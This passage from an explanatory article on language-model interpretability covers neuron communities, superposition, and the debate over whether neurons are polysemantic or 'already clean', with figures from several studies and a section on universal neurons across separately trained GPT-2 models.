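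Shilov and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6-terra, sort 5,281 communities by function. It found that 42% handle common phrases and another 20% hold back a particular word, while less than 4% retrieve facts, copy or calculate. Only 3% handle grammar, but they accounted for 15% of the prompts on which any of the sorted communities passed. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be inaccurate. Even so, few of these functions resemble the tasks that other researchers have picked, such as judging sentiment or answering questions about law, so the model may not have a separate unit of "sentiment neurons" to find.

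### How much text the groups account for

At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. This falls to 8.7% if the same community must pass in at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for at least twelve layers. Communities of at most 16 neurons cover 6.7% of the prompts on their own. Coverage was almost identical (10.2%) on the prompts used to find the communities, so the communities carry over well to new text from the same sources.

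Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained", but they are explained only in a narrow sense. At the lowest threshold, a few neurons replace one of the model's 32 feed-forward layers, for one token. The attention heads, the other layers and the processing of all earlier tokens are unchanged. The always-on neurons also contribute alongside the communities.

Some of the 10.3% is due to chance. In a smaller experiment with about a million prompts, the real communities covered 9.9%. Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between communities within each layer. This kept the size and layers of every community but broke up the groups. The scrambled communities still covered 2.9%. With thousands of communities and many choices of layers for each, some will pass because they happen to include one influential neuron. This is less likely to explain the results for four or twelve layers, where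 a scrambled community would need suitable neurons in several layers.

The same experiment compared ways of scoring neurons. Scoring by gradient alone led to 6.3% coverage. Scoring by activation alone led to 2.7%, slightly less than the scrambled communities, so how strongly a neuron fires is a poor guide to which neurons determine a prediction together.

The failures on the other 90% of prompts could come from either the method or the model. The method uses only the last token, so it misses neurons that process the numbers in "2+5=" before the model reaches the equals sign. For each value of γ, it puts every neuron in one community, although a neuron may belong to several. A prompt also fails automatically if removing the chosen layers changes the prediction too little. Gathering more text of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, because using ten times as many prompts raised coverage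 only from 9.9% to 10.3%. However, those two figures come from different test prompts.

The model may also spread many computations over too many neurons for any small group to account for them. Shilov and colleagues speculate that dedicating neurons to one function is worthwhile only if the function is common and needs an exact answer, such as closing a bracket. They note that common functions are also the easiest for their method to find.

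### More features than neurons

A general objection to tying abilities to neurons is that a model may have to represent far more features than it has neurons. It could do this by representing each feature with a combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks learn to do this when few features are active at once.

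Two neurons, for example, can store three features if their activations can be negative.

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can read a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's row, adding the results and setting a negative total to zero. If only A is active, A reads as 1, while B and C come to −0.5 and read as zero. If B and C are active together, the activations are −1 and 0, and B and C each read as only 0.5. The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

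Neuron 1 responds to all three features, so it is polysemantic. A researcher whose dataset contained only feature A would mistake it for a neuron specific to A. Setting it to zero would erase A, but it would also weaken B and C from 1 to 0.75. If many neurons are polysemantic, a list of neurons found on one dataset reflects only one of each neuron's functions.

Early studies of language models found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one pattern. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a 2020 study of a small language model found that each neuron responded to an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for features in the Pythia models with sparse probes, which are limited to a few neurons. It found some neurons with one clear meaning, but also groups of polysemantic neurons that together represented a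 phrase such as "social security". The models' weights suggested that superposition was most common in the early layers.

### The case for cleaner neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejected superposition as the main explanation, a view he had helped establish. He works at Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the Shilov team also work. He now thinks neurons mostly take on related jobs during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". If you saw only the first and last, you would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

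Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. Counting poles instead of neurons makes it easier to reach a high figure. For example, Arora and colleagues linked one Llama neuron to a Portuguese word when its activation was positive and to English plural subjects when it was negative. That neuron could count as two poles with one job each. Cammarata says the figure also depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

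In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The model hasn't changed, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the standard too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

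For researchers who remove neurons to test a task, the extent of polysemanticity matters more than its cause. Switching off the "do it yourself" neuron would affect every text in which it is active, even if its functions developed from one another in a sensible way.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Within the chosen experts, they kept the 7.8% of neurons with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Another model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were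 random text. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, though only where the neuron fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues found one dominant function for most neurons but accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

A small share of neurons can be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply also points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched the one expert that processes every token. If that expert's neurons are counted, their model kept about 18% of the neurons in use.

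These numbers are consistent with the six neurons for "an". Those six determine one choice about the next word within six layers, while the 286,000 have to preserve the model's predictions in general, in every layer at once. The numbers also show that a short list of neurons covers only a small part of the total computation.

Part of the disagreement is about what a neuron's meaning is. Most studies describe the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the Gospels. In both cases it promotes "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the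 time or less, though it could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that one usually has to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong, much as with the redundant contributions to "an".

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

If a neuron is a natural unit of computation, one might expect similar neurons to form whenever someone trains a similar model. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this on five GPT-2 models that differed only in the random seed. They ran 100 million tokens through all five and computed the correlation between the activations a and b of every pair of neurons from different models:

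r = average of (a − mean of a)(b − mean of b) / (σₐ × σ_b)

where σₐ and σ_b are the standard deviations. Only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same inputs. Most of these had a clear meaning. Some had recognisable jobs, such as switching off an attention head, making the model more or less certain of its next token, or ruling a particular set of tokens in or out.

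For the great majority of neurons, then, an index found in one model doesn't lead to a close match even in a model with the same design. Matching should be harder between models that differ in size or design. The neurons' functions may recur much more often than the neurons themselves. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) notes that polysemantic neurons are hard to compare directly, and that a comparison of autoencoder features found significant alignment between models.

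Redundant voting would also hide similarities between models. If one model promotes vowels after "an" with six neurons and another with nine, in different proportions, the two groups do the same job, but there may be no strongly correlated pair of neurons across the models. Matching whole communities would be a fairer test. One could run the method of Shilov and colleagues on two of the GPT-2 models and check whether each community in one has a counterpart in the other that passes on the same prompts.
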